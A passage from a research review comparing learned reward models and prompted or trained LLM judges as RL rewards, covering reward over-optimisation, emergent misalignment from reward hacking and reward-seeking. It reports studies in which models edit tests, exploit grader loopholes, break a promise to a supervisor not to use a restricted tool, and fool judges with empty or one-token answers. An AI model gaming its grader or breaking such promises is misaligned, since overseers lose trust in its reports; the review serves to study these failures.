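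| Source of the reward | Kind of scorer | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | Learned reward model | 29.8% | 13.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Learned reward model | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Learned reward model | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted judge | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted judge | 38.8% | 17.8% |
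| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted judge | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Trained judge | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The trained judge produced the best policy on both subjects. It beat the same model without training by 1.5 points in mathematics, and it beat GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that had supplied its labels, by 2.1.

Training the judge probably improved mathematics scores, but only by a point or two. Most of the lead comes from one test set, the 2024 Harvard-MIT tournament, where the trained judge's policy scored 33.3% and the prompted judge's scored 26.7%. Averaged over the other four test sets, the scores were 45.9% and 45.7%, and the published results table gives no error ranges. The trained judge also led in a second pair of runs, in which both judges saw reference answers, by 43.2% to 41.2%.

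The labels may explain part of the gain. The judge's training data draws on two collections of problems, both of which include reference answers. If GPT-OSS-120B used those answers when labelling, the trained judge learned from information that the prompted judges in the table did not have.

RLLM offers little support for keeping a learned reward model. Three of the four prompted judges beat all three reward models in mathematics, although the two largest judges fell slightly behind Skywork in physics. Size accounts for some of the judges' advantage, since the reward models had only seven or eight billion parameters. In the fairest comparison in the table, the Skywork reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge finished within 0.3 points of each other in mathematics. Whitehouse and colleagues used off-the-shelf reward models and did not train one on the policy's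 own answers, so these results don't show how well such a model would have done.

Training on the policy's own answers mattered a great deal. Whitehouse and colleagues repeated the recipe with answers written by other models. A judge trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B led to a policy that scored 41.1% in mathematics, and one trained on Qwen3-8B's answers led to 40.4%. Both are below the 41.9% from simply prompting the same model. Each judge had become more accurate on the kind of answer it trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to a different policy. A developer who switches to a new policy may therefore have to collect new answers and retrain the judge.

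Training the judge used 128 H200 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy. The trained judge still has 32 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning for every rollout, so training it doesn't reduce inference compute. No scorer in this study combines the low compute requirements of a small reward model with the accuracy of a large trained judge.

### A more accurate scorer may not train a better policy

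Developers usually choose a scorer by its accuracy on labelled examples, because training a policy with every candidate is expensive. When Whitehouse and colleagues chose Skywork-Reward-V2, it was the best public reward model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, but the policy they trained with it gained less than a point in mathematics. They note that the RewardBench 2 paper also found that the highest-scoring reward models don't reliably produce the best policies.

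Whitehouse and colleagues also measured how often their judges correctly marked the policy's answers as right or wrong. This accuracy is fairly loosely related to the policies' results.

| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Policy's score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 56.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted, with reference answer | 70.6% | 40.7% |
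| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted, with reference answer | 87.1% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained, with reference answer | 92.4% | 43.2% |

Giving the large prompted judge a reference answer raised its accuracy by 17 points, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. Without a reference answer, training the judge raised its accuracy by 11 points and the policy's score by 1.5. A small judge that was only slightly more accurate than chance still improved the policy by more than three points, much as a weak judge did for summaries. Training that small judge did not help, and Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a judge must be substantially more capable than the policy for training it to be useful.

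Part of their explanation is that the policy learns nothing from a problem when all eight answers are wrong, even with a perfect judge. The type of error a judge makes also matters, and accuracy does not measure it.

This weakens the case for training a scorer, because much of that case rests on benchmark accuracy. It equally weakens any argument for a prompted judge that rests on the judge's agreement with people. With either one, the developer has to train a policy to find out whether it works as a reward.

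### Scorers compared on open-ended requests

The RLLM results for trained judges cover only mathematics and physics. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares scorers on general requests. It uses each scorer to choose between pairs of answers, then trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the choices with DPO. The scoring is finished before training starts, so the experiment tests the quality of the scorer's preferences but not how well it scores answers from a changing policy.

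The last column below averages three win rates on chat benchmarks, one from Arena-Hard and two from AlpacaEval. The accuracy column averages two benchmarks on which the scorer picks the better of two answers.

| Source of preferences | Kind of scorer | Accuracy | Policy's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| ArmoRM | Learned reward model | 79.1% | 42.2% |
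| Skywork-RM | Learned reward model | not given | 47.1% |
| RubricRM | Trained judge with rubrics | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| RightDiff, 8B | Trained judge with rubrics | 81.1% | 48.7% |

Training on GPT-4o's scores left the policy worse than it started, while every trained scorer in the table improved it. Skywork-RM, an ordinary reward model, did as well as RubricRM and came within two points of the best judge. These results are much better evidence for learned reward models than anything in RLLM.

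Accuracy doesn't predict this ranking either. GPT-4o was the second most accurate scorer listed, and RubricRM was the least accurate. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy by showing it two answers together, but for policy training they had it score answers one at a time, so its poor result may be due as much to the scoring method as to the lack of training. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a prompted judge from 2026 might do considerably better. The experiment tests neither possibility.

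RightDiff also illustrates how much work it can take to train a good judge. The judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into a short rubric, and uses the rubric to pick a winner. To teach it this procedure, Chen and colleagues had a model with 397 billion parameters annotate about 109,000 preference pairs, then trained the judge in two stages.

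A trained judge can exploit its own training reward. In one comparison, the second stage of training gave the judge a point for every correct verdict, and the judge learned shortcuts. The share of verdicts that were correct but lacked the right supporting evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%, and accuracy on the harder benchmark fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The final version rewards only correct verdicts and scales the reward by how well the judge's listed differences and rubric match reference evidence. This cut the share of unsupported verdicts to 5.1% and raised accuracy to 76.1%, but it required another language model to compare the evidence.

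### Where general models beat trained verifiers

Supporters of prompted judges can point to a separate experiment in the RLLM paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other symbolic objects. The scorer only had to decide whether the policy's answer was equivalent to a reference answer. The policy's average over eight test sets rose from 13.3% to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as a prompted judge, but fell to 9.5% with a small model fine-tuned for this kind of checking.

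A test of checking accuracy makes it less likely that the fine-tuned checker's small size (1.5 billion parameters) explains much of that gap. On the 168 disputed cases described earlier, a general model with 4 billion parameters agreed with people 92.3% of the time, and a fine-tuned verifier with 32 billion agreed 91.7% of the time, a difference of one case. GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95.2% of the time.

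Training a scorer seems to help when its training examples closely resemble the answers it will grade, and can hurt when they don't. The verifier that failed on symbolic answers did nearly as well as GPT-OSS-120B when the training problems mostly had short numerical answers. A general judge does better on new kinds of answers, and the next general model may erase a gain of one or two points from training.

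### Writing a prompt is also a way of fitting

Developers usually try several versions of a grading prompt and keep the one that agrees best with a set of labeled examples. This is much simpler than training a scorer, but the prompt can still overfit to those examples.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from several months of running systems that improve their own prompts. One judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code, the judge matched the human score exactly on 80% of them (12 of 15). On the full suite of 54 directories, the same prompt matched on 51.9% (28 of 54). It therefore matched on 16 of the 39 directories not used for tuning, or 41%.

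Some of this drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges this and describes it as an instance of the problem the paper warns about. A judge that agreed well with people could still disagree with that model, so its agreement with people on the full suite could be higher than 51.9%.

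A fall of this kind is still to be expected when a prompt is chosen on 15 examples. A prompt whose true agreement rate with people is 52% has about a 2.5% chance of matching at least 12 of 15 labels. If a developer tries 20 such prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. Even for a single prompt chosen in advance, an observed agreement of 80% on 15 examples has a standard error of about 10 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points takes roughly 700 labelled examples that were not used to choose the prompt.

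Wahi's rewrites of the rubric did not improve the judge. With the first version, the judge agreed with 46.3% of the labels on the full suite. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened definitions, capped the score for known defects and added checking steps, but agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, a range of two directories. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording but had the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after it, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

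An automated search for a better prompt can select a useless one. In an early prototype, Wahi's optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The software couldn't read the judge's resulting output and silently recorded a score of 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as its best prompt.

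The example suggests that a developer can't just write a few sentences of prompt and skip the labelling. Prompting still takes less work than training, since hundreds of labels may be enough where a reward model needs tens of thousands. Trained scorers overfit too, as the RLLM judges did when they learned from another model's answers.

### Lightly adapted judges

A developer can also train a small part of a general judge and leave the rest alone. Agnihotri and Pandey (2025), in *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges*, take a frozen model with seven billion parameters, give it a one-line rubric and add a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Training leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it was and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

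$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction uses a $B$ with 16 columns and an $A$ with 16 rows. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Agnihotri and Pandey report training the same share of the model's parameters.

They report 96.2% accuracy on the original RewardBench, ahead of specialised reward models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The best scorer in Chen and colleagues' tests reached 90.4% on that benchmark. If the result holds up, developers may be able to get most of the benefit of training a scorer at a small fraction of the usual cost, while keeping a rubric that people can read and edit.

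The adapter brings back a training set and a training run, so the result is a trained judge, though one that takes few resources to train. The 96.2% is accuracy on a fixed benchmark, and such accuracy predicted very little about the policies in RLLM and RightDiff.

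## The case that any fixed scorer will be exploited

Prompted judges and trained reward models usually both stay fixed while the policy changes. Some researchers think this matters more than the main disagreement between their supporters, over which gives better scores. A scorer that overrates some kind of poor answer does so as much on the last update as on the first, so the whole run pushes the policy towards such answers. On this view, replacing a reward model with a judge exchanges one set of exploitable errors for another.

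### How optimisation selects for errors

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Selecting the highest-scoring answers therefore favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality $X$ and an error $Z$, which are independent and normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

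$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of any high score is error, on average. In best-of-n sampling, software draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 16 answers scores 2.5 on average, with 1.25 points from quality and 1.25 from error. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6, with 2.3 points from each. The gap between score and quality grows with $n$, but quality keeps rising too.

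Random error of this kind makes training less efficient without making the policy worse, which is consistent with the good policies that Lee and colleagues trained with a weak judge. Quality falls only if the scorer errs in a particular way among the answers it scores highest. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that length is good in itself. Once the policy writes answers longer than any in that data, further length raises the score without improving the answer.

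*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute exactly, in which the policy can write only five answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer ranks the three common answers correctly and badly overrates the two rare ones. A developer who checked it on 100 typical answers would expect about four bad mistakes. Best-of-n sampling with this scorer gives the following averages.

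| Answers drawn | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

With eight draws, the selected answer is usually C, the best one. With 512 draws, E has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, and it is selected whenever it appears.

Reinforcement learning can reach the same result gradually. In GRPO, if E appears in a group with any other answer, it has the highest score and therefore the largest advantage, so the update makes it more likely to appear again. An answer that initially appears once in 200 attempts can become the policy's usual one, even if the policy has no understanding of the scorer.

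### The first systematic measurement

Researchers had often seen quality fall during training, but measuring the fall in detail would have required human ratings at every stage. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters. They treated its score as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

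With both methods, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Here $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off.

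Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 draws (a KL divergence of about 10). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it gives an infinite slope.

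The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gain at the peak is $\beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$. The gain returns to zero where $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is $e$ (about 2.7) times as far from the start as the peak.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The gold reward peaks at $d = e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The gain there is 1.8 standard deviations of the gold reward. By $d = e^{2.5}$, about 12.2, or a KL divergence of about 148, the gain has disappeared, and further training leaves the policy worse than when it started.

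Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If this holds throughout a run that peaks after 300 updates, the run will have lost all its gain after about 815.

### What moves the peak

The peak's position depends heavily on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore allow much more training.

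In the reinforcement learning experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A better scorer therefore delays the decline but does not rule it out, because the formula has a peak for any $\beta$ above zero.

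Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a more capable policy does not necessarily exploit a scorer sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

They also used the formula to estimate what happens when developers replace the scorer during training. If a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a freshly trained reward model for each stage, the gain becomes

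$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The peak is now $k$ times as far from the start, and the maximum gain is $k$ times as large. In effect, the policy trains against each scorer only up to that scorer's peak. With four reward models and the same constants as before, the maximum gain would be 7.2 instead of 1.8.

This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't change between stages and that the distances can be added together. The real benefit seems to be smaller. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a reward model as the gold standard, reports that over-optimisation decreased as developers renewed the reward model. However, the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. Keeping the scorer fixed therefore makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause.

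Gao and colleagues give three reasons for caution about their curves. The gold reward was itself a model with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. The setup also can't capture the ways real human labels can differ from what people actually want. Finally, they thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

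### The same curve without a reward model

If over-optimisation came only from having a separate reward model, removing that model would cure it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests methods without a separate reward model, including DPO.

DPO relies on a known solution to the standard training objective. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

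$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Solving this equation for the reward shows that every policy implies a reward, $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy to fit the labelled pairs, without using a scorer to grade new answers.

Rafailov and colleagues trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each setup with seven penalty weights so that the policies would move different distances from the starting model. As the gold measure, they used GPT-4's preferences between the policies' summaries and those in the dataset.

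With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the policy moved further away. Under the weaker penalties, policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about equally well, so these data give no reason to prefer either curve.

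Length was only part of the problem. Correcting for length changed the relationship between distance and win rate, but the decline remained.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause may differ from the one in ordinary RLHF. A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the DPO loss depends only on those answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the dataset contains two labels that rank the first two answers in opposite orders. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and puts 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

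These experiments are good evidence that removing the reward model doesn't remove over-optimisation, but weaker evidence about prompted judges. In DPO the preference data is fixed and nothing evaluates the policy's new answers, whereas a judge evaluates every rollout and can in principle give a strange one a low score. A judge's errors also don't come from a small preference dataset. The experiments used a prompted judge, GPT-4, as the gold measure, so some of the measured rise and fall could reflect GPT-4's biases.

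### How far a scorer can support optimisation

Developers would benefit from knowing in advance how much training a given scorer can support. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no policy can gain more than

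$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to any one prompt.

The first limit, $K$, applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contains no information about the quality of any others. Even knowing exactly which of the compared answers is best would bring only a limited gain, because the best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

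In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Doubling $M$ justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence. Increasing it 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues checked this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of preference data $M$, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from $\sqrt{\log M}$, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ did significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Returns to preference data clearly diminish fast, though the exact form is less certain.

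In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, and they leave testing on policy training for later. The theorem puts a ceiling on the gain but doesn't show that quality must fall when a policy exceeds its budget, since that depends on how the scorer scores answers its data didn't cover. The theorem is also little help to a developer with a prompted judge, who has no $M$ to put into the formula.

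Wahi describes a different limit that applies to any scorer. If the scorer's error always lies within a range of width $w$, the average error can grow during training by at most

$$w \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02, this is a tenth of the range. At 2 it is the whole range, so the formula guarantees nothing at or above that value. The illustrative peak above came at a KL divergence of 20. The guarantee is sound, but it is useful only for a policy that has changed very little.

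Wahi's paper reports no new experiments on language models. It is mainly useful here for showing that optimising against an imperfect scorer doesn't have to make quality rise and then fall. A scorer that adds 0.2 to every answer's true quality gets every score wrong but ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of optimisation against it does any harm. In the five-answer example, suppose instead that the scorer gives 0.90 to answer A, which is worthless and which the policy initially writes half the time, and at most 0.85 to any other answer. Choosing the higher-scoring of two draws then cuts average quality from 0.31 to 0.18, so quality falls from the start and there is no peak at which to stop.

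### The hypothesis about any fixed scorer

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind extended the argument to every kind of scorer. They hypothesise that "strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit flaws unless something added to the training prevents it.

They hypothesize that any fixed scorer will be exploited, but their own evidence is fairly narrow. It comes from training policies on competition mathematics against a fixed judge, whose scores kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall. The policies in the main experiments also became more capable than their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines with other scorers and on other tasks, which makes the hypothesis more plausible.

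The claim that any fixed scorer will be exploited assumes that no scorer ranks every possible answer correctly, since one that did would give a policy nothing to exploit. For essays or advice, such a scorer would have to correctly rank an enormous range of texts, including many that no person would write, and it seems safe to assume that no existing judge can. It is less obvious whether training would reach the texts on which the judge is wrong. In the five-answer example, best-of-8 sampling gave an excellent result even though the scorer's worst error was 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

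The word "strong" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a run ends with no sign of exploitation, supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the optimisation wasn't strong enough. The hypothesis also sets no threshold, so a developer planning a run of 300 updates can't tell whether 300 counts as strong.

The argument also covers only scorers that never change. Wahi distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which developers repair the evaluator as the policy exploits it. Moonshot's judge for Kimi K2 is an example of co-adaptation, because the company kept updating it during training.

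### Why the harm may go beyond poor answers

Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry less about the worse answers that exploitation produces than about what else the policy learns. If worse answers were the only problem, a developer could compare the trained policy with the old one and discard the trained one. They describe a coding agent that finds it can edit the tests meant to check its work. Training rewards this, and if it happens often enough, the agent may learn a general disposition to act as if the ends justify the means. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training causes harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

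Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in its coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using two open models from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. They trained the models on programming problems in an environment with deliberate loopholes. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them; in others, the model had already learned about them from about 70,000 synthetic documents.

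When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them in most runs. With documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. The effects on other behaviour varied. The Olmo models trained on documents had overall misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%, and much of this came from a single test, Frame Colleague, on which one model behaved badly 65% of the time. The same model scored 4% on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to hack and became significantly less misaligned.

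Some of the misalignment had other causes. In two of the four models, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues report consistent reward hacking but inconsistent emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier paper, found even less misalignment in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking in code. The model scored 0% on the paper's main misalignment test, the same as a version that hadn't learned to hack. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they also tested for deception. They also found that the hacking version showed more activity in an internal feature they associate with a toxic persona. Reward hacking can evidently lead to other bad behaviour, but not reliably.

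A second concern is that training may teach a model to form a picture of whatever is grading it and act on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

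Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model, on the other hand, behaves well whenever it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. It then looks the same as a model that wants to do what its developers intend, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect.

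To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy then favours the behaviour its grader rewards, the size of the difference between the copies measures reward-seeking.

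They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
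|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences on coding style more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. Their tendency to favour users or company leadership over other parties changed comparatively little. A separate comparison links reward-seeking to reward hacking. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for one that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly shifted much less.

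Gao and colleagues warn about policies that deliberately manipulate their scorers. In the five-answer example, E becomes common only after the policy happens to write it. A policy that reasons about its grader might work out what the grader overrates and try that first, so the decline could begin sooner and be steeper than the older curves predict. No experiment described here measures whether this happens.

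This evidence also comes from graders other than prompted judges. The loopholes in Golechha and colleagues' experiments were in automatic tests of code, and the grader in the documents for o3 checked answers by rule. Both concerns may apply just as much to judges, since a judge is also a flawed grader. But learning to flatter a judge with confident prose may not generalise the way learning to tamper with tests does.

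### How soon the peak comes

The case against fixed scorers is weakest on timing. Even if quality always falls eventually, a developer who stops training before then has a better policy than they started with, and only had to write a prompt to build the scorer.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues is fairly kind to developers who stop early. If a policy stops at $c$ times the distance of the peak, the share of the maximum gain that it keeps is

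$$\frac{R(c\, d_{\text{peak}})}{R(d_{\text{peak}})} = c\,(1 - \log c)$$

whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85% of the gain. Going twice as far as the peak keeps 61%, and going 2.7 times as far keeps nothing. So if the peak's position is uncertain, it is better to stop too soon than too late.

Stopping early still requires a rough idea of where the peak is. Suppose a developer believes that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and cautiously stops at half the predicted distance to the peak. If $\beta$ is really 0.4, the policy keeps 99% of the available gain. If it is 0.6, the policy goes far past the peak and keeps about 7%. None of the studies discussed here reports these constants for prompted judges.

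Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments show how much a policy can improve before its accuracy peaks and why it is hard to stop training there. The judge's accuracy on the problems was 66.7%, and the policy started slightly below that. Trained on the judge's scores, the policy peaked at 72.6%, while a policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The judge's scores therefore produced more than half of the possible improvement before the policy learned to exploit them. But the researchers could identify the best checkpoint only because they had the correct answers. They point out that developers don't have these answers for the tasks where they need a judge, and that training past the peak is harmful.

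A developer could have people rate samples from a few checkpoints, which is far less work than labelling a training set. The ratings would show where answer quality peaked, but they would tell the developer less about reward-seeking, which rose over the o3 run and was already measurable at the early checkpoint.

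## Whether prompted judges are exploited as reward models have been

If the argument against fixed scorers is right, policies will exploit prompted judges much as they have exploited learned reward models. Published training runs include clear examples of both, but researchers have described only a handful in any detail, and OpenAI has not said what kind of scorer it used in two of the best-known cases.

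### Nonsense that scored well

In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human choices. To test how far they could optimise against an early version of this reward model, they trained a series of policies with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written.

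A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted that labellers would like the summaries even more, but labellers liked them less. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. Over 48 tokens, the upper limit for the human-written summaries, this averages 5.2 per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely as before reinforcement learning. The policy used the same few stock phrases whatever the post was about, misspelled words, strung question marks together, swore, and often closed with a plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Many of the posts ask for advice, so the reward model may have learned to favour summaries that include a request for help, and the policy may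 have exaggerated that feature.

The reward model was still useful within limits. Labellers preferred summaries from the largest policy in the main experiments to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to pick the best of several summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

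*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collapse with a prompted judge. The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and replied yes or no to whether the two answers matched. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped answering the questions and wrote only the opening of an answer, such as a heading or a statement that the reasoning would follow, but the judge kept marking this correct.

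Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and short openings in four languages. The questions came from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning. None of the ten answers contains a solution, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Kind | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Prompted | 80.6% | 95.1% |
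| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompted | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | Prompted | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | Trained | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | Trained | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | Trained to reject empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

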